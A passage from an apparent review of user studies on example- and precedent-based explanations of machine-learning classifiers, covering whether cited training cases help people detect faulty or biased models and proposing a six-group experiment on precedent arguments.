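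| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Among people without a warning, the training images lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. The images made people warier of both models without helping them tell the two apart. With the other two explanations, people rated the models a point apart, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. The result for training images may partly reflect a poor estimate of influence, because the team calculated influence on a simpler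 model that imitated the network.

A separate analysis of hand X-rays, without participants, suggests why training images helped so little. Here the planted signals marked X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. When the X-ray under examination had no planted signal, the team could not tell the faulty model from the sound one by the classes of the top-ranked training images. When it did have one, the faulty model's list contained more images with the signal, but the share of images from the correct class also rose, which the team warns could create "illusory confidence". X-rays of young hands with the signal look like excellent precedents for a decision about another such X-ray, so the user has to notice the signal and wonder whether it matters.

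It is therefore critical which decision the auditor examines. An auditor who already suspects the tag can pick an X-ray that has one and check whether the cited cases have one too, but an auditor who doesn't suspect it has no reason to do either. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but are unreliable for discovering an unknown one. For training images, their user study doesn't support even the first half of that conclusion, since people who were given a warning still rated both models 3.

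*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown flaws, but it assesses them computationally, without users. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the test by Adebayo and colleagues with training cases.

### Judging single predictions

In other experiments, people judge one prediction at a time. Ford and colleagues used a twin system to explain a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits. They recruited 349 people for two experiments. One group saw each classification with the three most similar training images, and the other saw it with three unrelated images. Everyone rated how correct each classification was, from 1 to 5.

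The similar images made no reliable difference to ratings of correct classifications. They made wrong ones seem slightly more correct, raising the average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. An earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane had found the same pattern. The examples did not change people's overall trust in the system in any of the three experiments, although trust fell in the two newer ones when the system made more mistakes.

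The examples improved neither accuracy nor trust, but they made errors a little easier to excuse. Ford and colleagues suggest that some participants may have given the network credit for treating similar images consistently, even when they knew its answer was wrong. In one error, the network read a 6 as a 0, and the similar images were training examples labelled 0 that looked like 6s. Anyone can see that a digit has been misread, but the user may have no independent way to recognise an error in a loan decision or a diagnosis, so a plausible precedent could be more misleading there.

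Results from harder tasks are mixed. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people approved or rejected eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only an AI's prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals (changes that would reverse the prediction). Feature explanations did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy overall, although people found them harder to understand.

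Cau and Spano also summarise earlier comparisons. In an income-prediction experiment by Chen and others (2023), people who saw examples were more accurate than people without AI help, as long as the AI was right. When it was wrong, feature explanations tended to make people rely on it too much. In a stock-trading task, however, Cau and other co-authors found that people followed a confident but wrong AI more often after seeing examples than after seeing features or rules. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study using images by Nguyen and others (2021), in which highlighting features was no more effective than showing similar training images.

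Even a consistent benefit in such tasks would be weak evidence that seeing training cases helps people detect misgeneralization. When the test cases resemble those in training, a user who accepts every prediction from a model with the wrong rule will score well without noticing that the rule is wrong. These experiments measure whether people know when to follow a prediction, but an auditor needs to know what the model will do when a pattern from the training cases no longer holds.

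### Judging fairness

People may also dislike being judged by someone else's case. Prakken and Ratsma cite a study by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, which used invented decisions about matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance. In one, a computer refuses a driver called Sarah the cheapest insurance, and the explanation describes Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year. Other explanations listed the influence of each input, stated what change would have reversed the decision, or reported statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

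When 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, the style made little difference. Another 65 people saw all four styles, and they rated decisions explained by a cited case as less fair and based on less appropriate factors. This difference was most consistent when compared with explanations that stated what would have to change for a different outcome. For loans, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. The lower ratings therefore seem to depend largely on people being able to compare the cited case with other styles of explanation.

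In interviews for the same study, one participant objected that a past employee performing poorly did not mean the next one would, because "there could've been other influencing factors". This is an informal attempt to distinguish a precedent. It also resembles van Woerkom's point that reoffending sets no precedent. Claire's accident was an event and not a decision, so treating Sarah differently would not be inconsistent with it.

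Prakken and Ratsma offer a different reading. They note that the experiments did not test how understandable the explanations were, and suggest that people may have understood the cited cases better and therefore judged the decisions to be less just. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) provides some support for this. It tested five tools for visualising biased models and found that the easier a visualisation was to understand, the more bias people perceived and the less they trusted the model. However, none of the tools cites past cases.

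The data from Binns and colleagues suggest the opposite. Participants who felt they better understood how the decision was made tended to consider it fairer (a correlation of 0.40). Feeling that one understands is different from understanding, so this does not refute Prakken and Ratsma. The decisions and explanations were also invented without a real model, so nobody can say whether the low ratings were perceptive or mistaken.

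Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a logistic regression to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, with race among its inputs. They trained a second version on data processed to remove most of the racial bias. Each of 160 people judged the fairness of six predictions. For two of the six, changing only the person's race would have reversed the original model's prediction. The case-based explanation reported what percentage of identical people in the training data had the predicted outcome, or described the nearest case if there was no exact match.

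Participants rated the original model as less fair than the corrected one, and they gave lower ratings to the predictions that depended on race. They distinguished those predictions better when they saw explanations of individual decisions than when they saw explanations of the whole model. The evidence for this advantage was stronger for explanations that named the change needed to alter the decision than for case-based ones, where it was only marginally significant. Fairness ratings were also slightly lower overall with case-based explanations, again with marginal significance.

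One kind of individual explanation tells an auditor that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. The other might report that only half of similar people reoffended, which shows that the decision was close but not that race changed the outcome. However, a few participants questioned the training data itself, and nearly all of those who did had seen explanations based on past cases or demographic statistics. Recognising the fault also depended on people's values. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor, and they did not rate the original model as less fair.

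### The missing test of full precedent arguments

No study seems to have shown people a full precedent argument, with a cited case, objections and replies. Prakken and Ratsma did not run a user study, and in 2022 they called for experiments with people. Peters and colleagues were still calling for a "systematic user study" in 2026, and they consider it an open question whether experts find arguments from precedent more intuitive than decision trees.

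The closest studies use kinds of argument other than precedent. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians rated whether arguments for a diagnosis were comprehensible, plausible and complete. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), 184 people exchanged arguments with an AI assistant about a venue for a company event. Neither study had participants look for a fault in a model.

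A full argument about Sarah's insurance would state an assumption that citing Claire's case alone leaves unstated. Suppose that risk rises with mileage and night driving and falls with age and experience. An opponent could distinguish Claire's case because Sarah drives 50 fewer miles a month and does less of her driving at night. The proponent could reply that Sarah is also three years younger and has a year less experience, which offsets this. The reader could then question whether the differences in age and experience are enough to offset the differences in driving.

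The reply might also mislead readers, because the proponent in AF-CBA nearly always wins and readers may take the win as a sign that the decision is sound. A good experiment would therefore test each part of the argument separately.

The welfare-benefit networks of Steging and colleagues would be suitable models. Two of them were almost equally accurate on ordinary cases, but only one had learned the age condition, so accuracy on those cases would hardly reveal which was faulty. Participants would learn the benefit's purpose and see decisions from one of the networks. The experimenters would randomly assign each participant to one of six groups.

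| What participants see with each decision | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Baseline |
| A cited precedent | Effect of the citation alone |
| The precedent and the opponent's objections | Effect of distinguishing |
| The full argument, including the proponent's replies | Whether replies expose the fault or hide it |
| The most influential training cases | Comparison with data attribution |
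| The precedent and irrelevant details, as long as the full argument | Effect of length alone |

The last group is necessary because people may be impressed by the amount of information alone. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested this with a biased model that made decisions about bar exam candidates, and found that such information led to unjustified support for the model. Different participants should also see different precedents, since dozens can be equally good and the result should not depend on which ones were chosen.

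Half of each group would receive a warning about age, to separate known flaws from unknown ones. The experimenters should also show some participants only randomly chosen applicants and others a mixture that includes contrasting cases, such as an approved 30-year-old who meets every other condition. The opponent will often have nothing to say about ordinary applicants. A contrasting case would reveal more, but choosing it already gives the participant a hint.

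Participants would then say whether they would use the network, name any condition it handles wrongly, and predict its decisions on new applicants. The useful measure for the first question is the share who reject the faulty network minus the share who reject the sound one. If 60% reject the faulty network and 55% reject the sound one, the explanation has mostly made people more likely to reject either network. Suspicion alone helps least with the predictions, because a participant has to work out that the faulty network will approve a 30-year-old and the sound one will not.
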